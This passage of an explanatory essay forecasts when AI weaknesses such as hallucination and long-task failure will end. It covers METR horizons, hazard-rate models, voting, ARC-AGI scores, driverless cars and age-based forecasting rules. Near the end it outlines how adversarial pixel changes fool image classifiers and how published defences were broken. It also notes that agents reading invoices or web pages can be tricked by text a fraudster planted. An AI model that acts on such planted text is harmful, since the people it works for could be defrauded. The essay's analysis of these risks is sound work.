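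Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, and telling models to check their own answers did not fully fix it. But versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because the system drops their earlier reasoning from the conversation, which leaves them less to imitate. Anyone extrapolating from model size alone would have expected the fault to last, but a change in training and setup removed it, at least on this task.

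The group also measured how many numbers leading models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's about 99.8%. That gap of under 0.2 percentage points per step corresponds to an eighteenfold difference in task length.

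These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, and adding numbers is easier to split up than most work. Office work may allow several good approaches, and workers can undo many mistakes. The study counted any error as a failure, even if the model later corrected it, but such corrections matter a lot in practice. A model that errs on 1% of steps and corrects none of its errors finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it catches and repairs nine in ten errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and it finishes 90%. However, the group also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA.

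### From steps to hours

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps that anyone could count. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford got round this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by using minutes of human work instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, where a minute is a minute of the time a person would need. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

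*P* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any success rate *s* is *h* × ln(*s*)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) makes the horizon ten times shorter.

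When Ord wrote, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close enough to METR's estimate of 15 given the noise. He argued that the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

A constant hazard fitted Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. METR originally estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, which under a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. METR later raised its 50% estimate to 320 minutes using its larger collection of tasks.

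METR's own logistic curve can accommodate this because its slope, *β*, can differ from model to model. The horizon at success rate *s* is

*h* × (1/*s* − 1)^(1/*β*)

A low *β* spreads the failures out, so the AI model fails more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones. With the right *β*, the logistic curve can fit any pair of horizons at 50% and 80%, so those horizons can't test the curve, although they did test Ord's model, which failed.

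The 27-minute figure is also uncertain because METR reads it off a fitted curve. METR tried alternative curves, and if the largest change it found for each horizon applied to Opus 4.5, the model's 80% horizon would be 54 minutes and its 50% horizon 188 minutes. A constant hazard would then predict an 80% horizon of 60 minutes, so at least part of the mismatch could come from the choice of curve.

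Stronger evidence against a constant hazard came from Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients last:

*P* = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*]

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but *k* showed no clear trend. For the people METR timed, *k* was about 0.37. Hamilton took this lower value to mean that people who understand a task well enough to start rarely fail later, while AI models keep failing at random.

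In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this and withdrew his hypothesis. He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a human-like *k*, which would have explained its odd pair of horizons, and was puzzled when it didn't.

He may have conceded too much. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whether the hazard falls during a task can't be determined from curves like these. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The agent would succeed on 55% of one-hour tasks, so a single constant hazard would predict 30% on two-hour tasks. It would actually succeed on 47%, because it fails most of the hard tasks within the first hour, and the second hour mostly tests it on easy ones. The averaged results therefore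 look like a falling hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. When Zhao compared them, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard, as would happen if errors led to more errors. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the lengths. These findings rely on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that separate runs are independent. Zhao's paper is also a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked the proofs.

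A forecaster who only wants the average success rate at a given task length can use the overall curve, whatever causes its shape. The cause matters more to a company trying to reduce failures. If an agent fails because some tasks are beyond it, the company needs a way to recognise those tasks, but if errors accumulate during the work, the company can gain more from checking the work along the way.

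### Eight-hour tasks at 99%

Claude Mythos Preview is the best starting point for estimating how long it would take AI to reach 99% success on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, because it is the most capable model with public 50% and 80% horizons. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) cites a post by Ethan Mollick that gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes.

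Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 16 hours × 0.0145, or about 14 minutes. Reaching eight hours requires 34-fold growth, or about 5.1 doublings. At roughly the recent rate of four months per doubling, that would take about 20 months.

For the logistic curve, the ratio of 3.1 to 16 gives a *β* of about 0.84. The 99% horizon is 16 hours × (1/0.99 − 1)^(1/0.84), or about 4 minutes. The required 115-fold growth takes 6.8 doublings, or 27 months. With a Weibull curve through the same two horizons, *k* is 0.69 and the required growth takes even longer.

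| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings to reach 8 hours | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 5.1 | 20 | 36 |
| Logistic | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes | 6.8 | 27 | 48 |
| Weibull | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes | 7.8 | 31 | 55 |

Counting from May 2026, when METR added the model to its tracker, the first two curves give dates between January and August 2028, and the Weibull gives December 2028. The constant-hazard date is probably the least reliable, since that curve misses the model's 80% horizon by two hours.

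The starting values could easily be wrong. The 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound, and raising it has opposite effects on the two main curves. If the true value is 32 hours, a constant hazard needs only 4.1 doublings. The logistic curve, however, becomes flatter if the 80% horizon stays at 3.1 hours. Its 99% horizon then falls to under a minute, and it needs 9.2 doublings, or about three years. Correcting for noise in the task lengths could instead make the logistic curve steeper. METR's tentative correction for Claude Opus 4.6 cut its 50% horizon by 36% and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. If the same correction applied to Mythos, the logistic curve would need only about 5 doublings.

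The calculation also assumes that the horizon doubles equally fast at every success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found almost identical doubling times in its original data, 207 days at 50% success and 204 days at 80%. METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend but has not measured them. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has since been unstable. It was between four and six in the original paper, about ten for Claude Opus 4.6, and at least five for Mythos. If the ratio shrinks in future models, they will reach 99% success sooner than the table suggests.

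The choice between two curves that fit equally well can matter more than it does in the Mythos example, where the gap is only twofold because both curves have to pass through the same two horizons. Ord notes that Hamilton's Weibull fits put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve predicts, a gap worth more than four doublings, or about 17 months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 re-analysis by Jonas Moss, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and finds that this alone moves 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and so are the dates in 2028. They are most useful for showing roughly how long the delay is. At recent rates, agents become reliable at eight-hour work roughly two or three years after they can do 16-hour work half the time, rather than a few months or several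 decades.

Confirming that a model fails less than 1% of the time would take extensive testing. A tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident, and METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A few broken tasks that no model could pass would also make a model this reliable look less reliable than it is.

### Adding reliability from outside the model

A company doesn't have to wait for the model itself to reach 99%. It can run the model several times and take the majority answer. If each try is right 90% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

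0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 99.1%

Taking a majority vote of five runs costs five times as much as a single run, which is often still inexpensive for AI work. The benefit depends on how accurate the model already is. If each run is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 68% of the time, and if each run is right 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time overall, but makes the same mistake every time on 8% of questions, perhaps because it misreads a term. If its other errors are random, a vote of five raises its accuracy only to 92%. If all its errors repeat on every run, voting gains nothing. Real agents repeat many of their errors. Zhao cites Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data, which found that a model's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent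 runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. Voting can fix some of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, but not the failures that recur on every run.

Automatic checking is more powerful where it is possible. With a perfect checker, only one of five tries has to be correct, which raises the success rate from 90% to 99.999%. An imperfect checker might accept every correct result but catch only nine errors in ten. If the model retries until a result passes, that checker still raises the success rate from 90% to 98.9%, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01). Using it on every step of a 100-step task would raise accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%.

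Software developers can already check their work with tests, and mathematicians can verify proofs with programs. For a legal memo or a hiring recommendation, the checker would have to be another model, which may miss the same errors as the first, or a person, whose time costs far more.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extreme demonstration of voting. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely as disks were added.

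Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh call to a language model, which sees only what it needs for that move. It discards answers with warning signs such as a badly formatted response, because these tend to go with faulty reasoning. It then keeps sampling until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

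1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*]

The error rate per step shrinks exponentially as *k*, the required lead in votes, rises. With 99.9% accuracy per call and no voting, a million correct moves in a row is practically impossible. With a lead of three votes, errors fall to about one in a billion steps, and the whole solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy per call, a lead of eight votes would finish the task about 98% of the time, using roughly ten calls per move. Meyerson and colleagues completed all the moves without an error and found that fairly small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

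Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting lengthened their running sums only slightly. Much of the difference may come from when the vote takes place. MAKER votes on every move, so it usually catches an error before the next move depends on it, whereas a vote on final answers comes too late to stop an error from spreading.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers acknowledge that a program could solve it outright, but they chose it to study long chains of steps. Someone has already worked out how to divide it into steps, and the position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next step. Each step also has one right answer under the chosen strategy, so a computer can count votes by matching identical answers. The method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one at any step, because adding votes would then make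 the mistake more certain.

When work is split this finely, a model given only the current position has no earlier errors to imitate, but it also can't detect that an earlier move was a mistake. *LEAD* (2026), which tests single-step methods on two puzzles, the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, calls this a "no-recovery bottleneck" in its subtitle.

Much office work lacks the features that make the puzzle easy to split. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Nobody can list the steps in advance, and a new model call given only the current code would lack the reasons behind it. Two good reports on the same question won't match word for word, so counting votes requires judging whether they agree. If the original request was ambiguous, every copy of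 the model may misread it the same way.

Some jobs contain parts that resemble the puzzle. When otto-SR screened citations for its systematic reviews, each decision was short, needed little beyond the article and the review's criteria, and ended in a yes or no that a computer can compare. METR would class this screening as one short task repeated many times, so voting could make it reliable long before any model can be trusted to design the review.

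## What happened to earlier AI weaknesses that seemed stuck?

Voting and checking work around a weakness but leave the model itself as unreliable as before. Some earlier weaknesses disappeared from the models themselves, a few of them very quickly after years in which building bigger models had hardly helped. The clearest case is a set of puzzles on which language models scored 0% in 2020 and 5% in 2024, until one model scored 87.5% later that year. Other weaknesses lasted longer. Driverless cars were seriously doubted about twenty years before they became a large commercial service. Attackers can still fool image classifiers, the programs that name what is in a picture, more than a decade after researchers discovered the problem.

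### The ARC puzzles

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a test that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as every object falling to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. The two people who first tried the hidden test puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

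ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI benchmark and GPT-4o scored 5%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold over roughly the same period. Anyone extrapolating from size alone had good reason to call the weakness permanent.

Programs built specially for the puzzles did better. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) recounts their history. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, scored 20% by searching through huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Four years later the record was only 33%, but a contest with over $1 million in prizes then raised it to 55.5% within five months. Most of the leading teams used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on each puzzle's examples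 just before it answers. Ryan Greenblatt instead had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He scored 43% this way, while GPT-4o scored 5% when simply asked for the answer. The models evidently had much of the ability already but lacked a way to use it.

In December 2024, a month after the contest ended, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, try a preview of its o3 model. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasons at length before it answers. An earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, had scored 18%, which was an early sign of the improvement. ARC Prize guessed that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning and uses a second model to judge them, but OpenAI had not explained how it worked.

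The method had changed, but OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The preview was also very expensive to run, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. ARC Prize's current figures are $26 per puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, while Chollet and colleagues estimated $200 and $20,000 in their ARC-AGI-2 paper. These four figures are all estimates because OpenAI hadn't published a price for the preview.

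When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it scored 41% or 53%, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. OpenAI confirmed in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that this was a different model from the one tested in December, with less computing power and no direct training on the puzzles. So the December result overstated what customers would get four months later. But even the lower score was eight times GPT-4o's, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to special training or unlimited spending.

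### Two harder versions

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but makes the solver combine several rules or apply one rule in steps that depend on each other. The best models, including the released o3, scored 3.0% in May, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. Because o3 could solve half of the old puzzles but almost none of the new ones, the broader difficulty with unfamiliar problems remained even though the weakness had ended on the earlier test.

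Scores on the second test rose much faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best contest entry had reached 24% by November 2025, at 20 cents per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% with software from the company Poetiq that made the model check and revise its answers. The software raised the cost from 81 cents to $31 per puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues suspect that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. They gave a version of Gemini 3 grids of numbers without mentioning colours or the name of the test. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. A developer could use a model to generate millions of such puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. The group can't tell whether any developer did this on purpose, or how much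 it helped.

Even if developers did, the progress is real for problems of that kind, though it is weaker evidence of progress on others. Chollet and colleagues conclude that developers can now reliably automate a kind of task, without new science, if the model knows enough about the subject and something can check its answers. They add that gathering the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so companies will start with profitable tasks.

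For its third test, ARC Prize switched from puzzles to small video games with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, defines the score for each completed level as

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

*h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed, *a* is the number the AI needed, and *S* is capped slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. One that takes five times as many scores 4%, and testers stop the model at that point.

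At the release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It would have earned 4% by finishing every level as slowly as the rules allow, so it must have failed most of them. The Decoder reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives a much higher figure, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard version, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other version keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two changes for an earlier model in July. As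 The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared the 99.9% with the earlier 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement for a few months, but part of the models' apparent weakness came from the harness.

With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to solve the games eventually, but with far more trial and error than people need. It found instead that leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as a person. A weakness like this can end abruptly, because models go from failing a level to playing it well with little in between.

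AI still costs far more than people to play the games. The standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, which ARC Prize says makes them a poor stand-in for the real world.

| Test | Released | Early score | Later scores | Time from release to first score above 50% |
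|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024); 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software, late 2025) | Under 10 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 0.50% | 30.2% (July 2026); 62.7% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |

The later tests arrived when developers already had reasoning models and knew that the results would get attention, so the last column is weak evidence that a fourth test will be beaten within weeks. Three tests from one organisation are also not enough to predict how quickly other weaknesses will end.

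### Legible text in pictures

When OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, the model could produce a convincing shop front but could not spell the name on the sign. Google showed that summer that larger models did better. The smallest version of its Parti model produced scribbles where the largest could write a short greeting. By the end of the year, Rosanne Liu, Dan Garrette and colleagues at Google had found a major cause of the misspellings. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, they explained that the part of the system that processes the user's request usually receives words in chunks instead of individual letters, so it may lack information about how a word is spelled. Models that received individual letters spelled rare words far more accurately.

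DALL-E 3 could often render a short phrase correctly in 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw menus and posters by March 2025. Nano Banana Pro, which made Mollick's slides possible, followed that November. The improvement took about three and a half years and came in several visible steps. It seemed sudden to people who make slides because one garbled word spoils a slide.

### Driverless cars

In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, which tried to separate the work computers could take over from the work they couldn't. They gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of the second kind, arguing that the driver takes in so much at once that it was hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules. That March, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best one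 travelled a little over seven miles.

The doubts about basic ability didn't last. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules of a left turn, but engineers got around this by having much of the system learn from examples.

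Over the next decade, companies missed their predicted dates for driverless cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later.

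By February 2026, Waymo was reporting more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, about as far as Americans as a whole drive every twenty minutes.

Waymo's safety record looks good. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared crash rates over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Levy and Murnane's left turn takes place. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and matching the cars' routes to comparable human driving is difficult, but the differences are too large for small errors in the comparison to explain. Deaths are too rare per mile for the researchers to conclude much about them.

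Waymo's driverless cars still need some human help. In an unclear situation, a car can request help from a remote assistant, who answers questions or suggests a path but does not steer. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This usually works well, but the assistants can't keep up if too many cars need help at once. That happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights and a large number of cars sent requests for confirmation at the same time. Some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

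Six years after Levy and Murnane's book, Google's announcement showed that a computer could handle ordinary traffic. Making it dependable enough to remove the driver took another ten years, and expanding beyond a few neighbourhoods took several more. A car can get through a demonstration by handling common situations, but a driverless service must also handle those that arise once in a hundred thousand miles, such as a flooded road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Forecasters who saw the demonstrations and expected a service within a few years were extrapolating from the easier part of the problem.

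### Adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make an image classifier misidentify almost any picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker finds the right change by calculating how each pixel affects the model's answer. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples and have since written thousands of papers on how to make and defend against them.

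A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and the score is the share of pictures the model still gets right. Ordinary classifiers score close to zero. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues raised this to about 46% by attacking the model during training and teaching it the right answers to the altered pictures. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024, while good classifiers get nearly every unaltered picture right.

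Many apparent solutions failed in between. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied mainly on making it harder for an attacker to calculate which pixels to change. The researchers found ways around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Bartoldson and colleagues also developed scaling laws that relate the score to model size and the quantity and quality of training data. From these, they predicted that the score would level off near 90%, and that getting much above their own result by scaling alone would be impractical. In a small test, they estimated that human performance would also level off at around 90%, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The remaining gap is therefore smaller than it looks, but closing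 it would still take a great deal of computing power or a new idea.

The problem has lasted so long partly because an attacker looks for the worst case. A model can improve on almost every possible alteration and still fail on the one the attacker finds. Attackers also adapt, so a defence that used to work may be useless against someone who has studied it. And companies had less reason to focus on the problem than on accuracy, because most people who use a classifier aren't trying to trick it.

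### How common are sudden ends?

These cases are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often a stuck weakness ends suddenly. The largest attempt to count abrupt progress in technology generally is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends, including bridge length, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs.

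For each trend, the researchers calculated the earlier rate of progress and how many years early each new record came. For example, if a machine managed 600 units five years ago and progress had been two units a year, a new machine that manages 800 is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be well outside it.

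Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so they treat 32% as an upper bound on the share in technology generally. Some of the trends cover centuries, so 32% also isn't the chance of a jump in the next two years. On average, there was one such discontinuity per thousand years of a trend's history.

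AI Impacts counts a jump in performance as a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, fell well short of that threshold. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, that is about four years of progress in one. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no ten-year discontinuity either.

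Sudden progress in AI can still matter when it falls short of a ten-year discontinuity, which is a very demanding standard in a field that moves this fast. If hallucination rates were halving every year, a fix that removed 90% of the remaining errors at once would equal only about 3.3 years of progress. AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity, but it could make a two-year forecast completely wrong.

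The size of a discontinuity also depends on which earlier results are used for comparison. On ARC-AGI-1, language models that answered directly gained 5 percentage points in four years, so the o3 preview's score of 87.5% equaled about 66 years of progress at that rate. Measured from the best earlier score by any method, the jump equaled about ten years of progress at the slow pace of 2020 to 2023, or less than a year and a half at the pace of the 2024 contest. These comparisons ignore small differences between the hidden sets of puzzles. People who had followed the contest had less reason to be surprised than those who had followed only large language models.

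Grace, who leads AI Impacts, describes a similar case in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly far enough to cross. She thinks someone who followed both trends could have predicted some jumps like this. Others, such as nuclear weapons, depended on newly discovered physics, and past trends in explosives would not have helped predict them.

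### Which cases come to mind

Sudden ends to AI weaknesses seem more common than they are, because people remember the stalls that ended and writers cover them more. A jump from 5% to 87.5% on a test in a few months makes headlines, and writers bring it up whenever someone says that AI can't do something. The fact that classifiers are still fairly easy to fool rarely makes headlines. If a forecaster lists past weaknesses from memory, most of them will probably be ones that have gone. A fairer method would be to take a list written at the time, such as the eight limitations in AISI's 2025 study, and check later what happened to every item.

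The other bias comes from the way researchers build benchmarks. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to be easy for people and hard for AI, and ARC Prize replaces each test once models do well on it. Scores on each new test therefore start near zero, however capable models have become, and can hardly fall. The rise from 3% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't show the end of a long stall, because the test had existed for only two months when models scored 3%. ARC-AGI-1 is better evidence, because language models failed at the same puzzles for four years.

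Tests of hallucination can have the same problem. SimpleQA's early error rates were high partly by design, so some of the later improvement was to be expected. METR's collection is less vulnerable because its tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and even weak models could do some of them.

### What hallucination and long-task failure resemble

Long software tasks resemble ARC-AGI-3 in that the model has to explore, remember what it has tried and correct its course, and a program can check whether it succeeded. Memory mattered a great deal in the games, and it matters at least as much in a task that lasts all day. A new training method or a better harness could plausibly lead to a large increase in the length of tasks that models complete half the time, perhaps within a single release. The comparison is weaker for long office tasks with no clear test of success, partly because a person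 can finish most of the ARC games in a few minutes and the rules stay the same throughout.

Raising the success rate on long tasks from 50% to 99% looks more like the problem of automating driving. Common problems disappear first, and the remaining ones are rare, varied and hard to practise for. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than consistency, which fits this pattern. Waymo's approach also fits, since it removed the driver but kept a remote assistant for cases the car couldn't settle by itself.

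Some kinds of hallucination are easier to reduce than others. For short questions with known answers, a developer can check every reply automatically and train the model to decline when it would probably be wrong. These conditions are close to those in which AI systems learned to solve the ARC puzzles, and the sharp drop in wrong answers between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini shows that this part of the problem can shrink in one generation. A false claim in a long report is harder to deal with, because it has more possible causes and there may be no answer key. The driving comparison fits this part better, but may even be too favourable, because a car company finds out about most of its crashes, while a false sentence in a report can go unnoticed for months, which gives developers less to learn from.

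Adversarial examples are the least similar, because most false statements arise without anyone trying to cause them. They become relevant when someone has a reason to mislead the model. An agent that handles invoices or reads web pages may read text that a fraudster wrote to trick it, and a low average error rate is little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Toner's warning about industries with adversaries applies here, and progress there could be much slower than elsewhere.

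However, driving probably isn't a good guide to how many years the last stage will take. A robotaxi company has to buy cars, get permits and prove itself city by city, and a single mistake can kill someone. A better language model can reach millions of users the day it is released, and an employer can try it on work where mistakes aren't serious. These differences should make the last stage shorter than it was for cars, at least in jobs where someone can correct an error before it does harm.

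## How can one estimate how long a weakness will last?

Some past weaknesses ended within months of a new test appearing, and others have lasted more than a decade, so history alone leaves a very wide range. A forecaster can try to narrow it by looking at how old a weakness is, how much work has gone into fixing it, or what causes it. Each approach needs a definite event to predict. Hallucination is shrinking gradually, so a forecaster has to pick a threshold for when it ends, such as the error rate at which a law firm would stop paying people to check every citation, and make a separate forecast for each threshold.

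### Age

Suppose a forecaster knew that a weakness had a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that it lasts *t* more years would be e^(−0.5*t*), or 61% for one year and 37% for two. These chances are the same whether the weakness is one year old or ten, so knowing its age wouldn't improve the forecast.

In practice nobody knows the hazard rate, and that makes age informative. A weakness that has lasted four years probably didn't have a high hazard rate, or it would have ended already. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out what follows if every constant rate between zero and some maximum *K* seems equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving to age *T* is then

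*S*(*T*) = (1 − e^(−*KT*)) / (*KT*)

If *K* is 1 a year, a weakness that has reached age four has an 81% chance of reaching five and a 68% chance of reaching six. The forecaster can infer from its survival that it was probably hard to fix all along, but it hasn't become harder to fix with age.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same numbers by a different route. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he saw no reason to think his visit fell at a special point in its life. That gave a 50% chance that he was seeing it during the middle half of its existence, which put its remaining life between two years eight months and 24 years. It fell 20 years later. He published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). In general form, something that has lasted *T* years will last at least *t* more with probability

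*T* / (*T* + *t*)

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so hallucination has been a well-known fault of a mass-market product for about four years. Gott's rule gives the problem an 80% chance of lasting at least one more year and a 67% chance of lasting at least two.

An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives an event that hasn't happened in *n* trials a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Counting each year as a trial, hallucination has an 83% chance of lasting another year. Counting months instead gives 80% for the same period, though the choice of unit shouldn't matter. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects this, and its version agrees with Gott's formula for something that has never happened.

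Gott tested his rule on Broadway plays and world leaders. Ord reports that 44 plays were running when the 1993 paper appeared, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the rule's 95% range. Gott's *Space Longevity* gives a success rate of 94.55% for 313 world leaders. These results are less impressive given how wide the range is. For a four-year-old weakness, it runs from about five weeks to 156 years.

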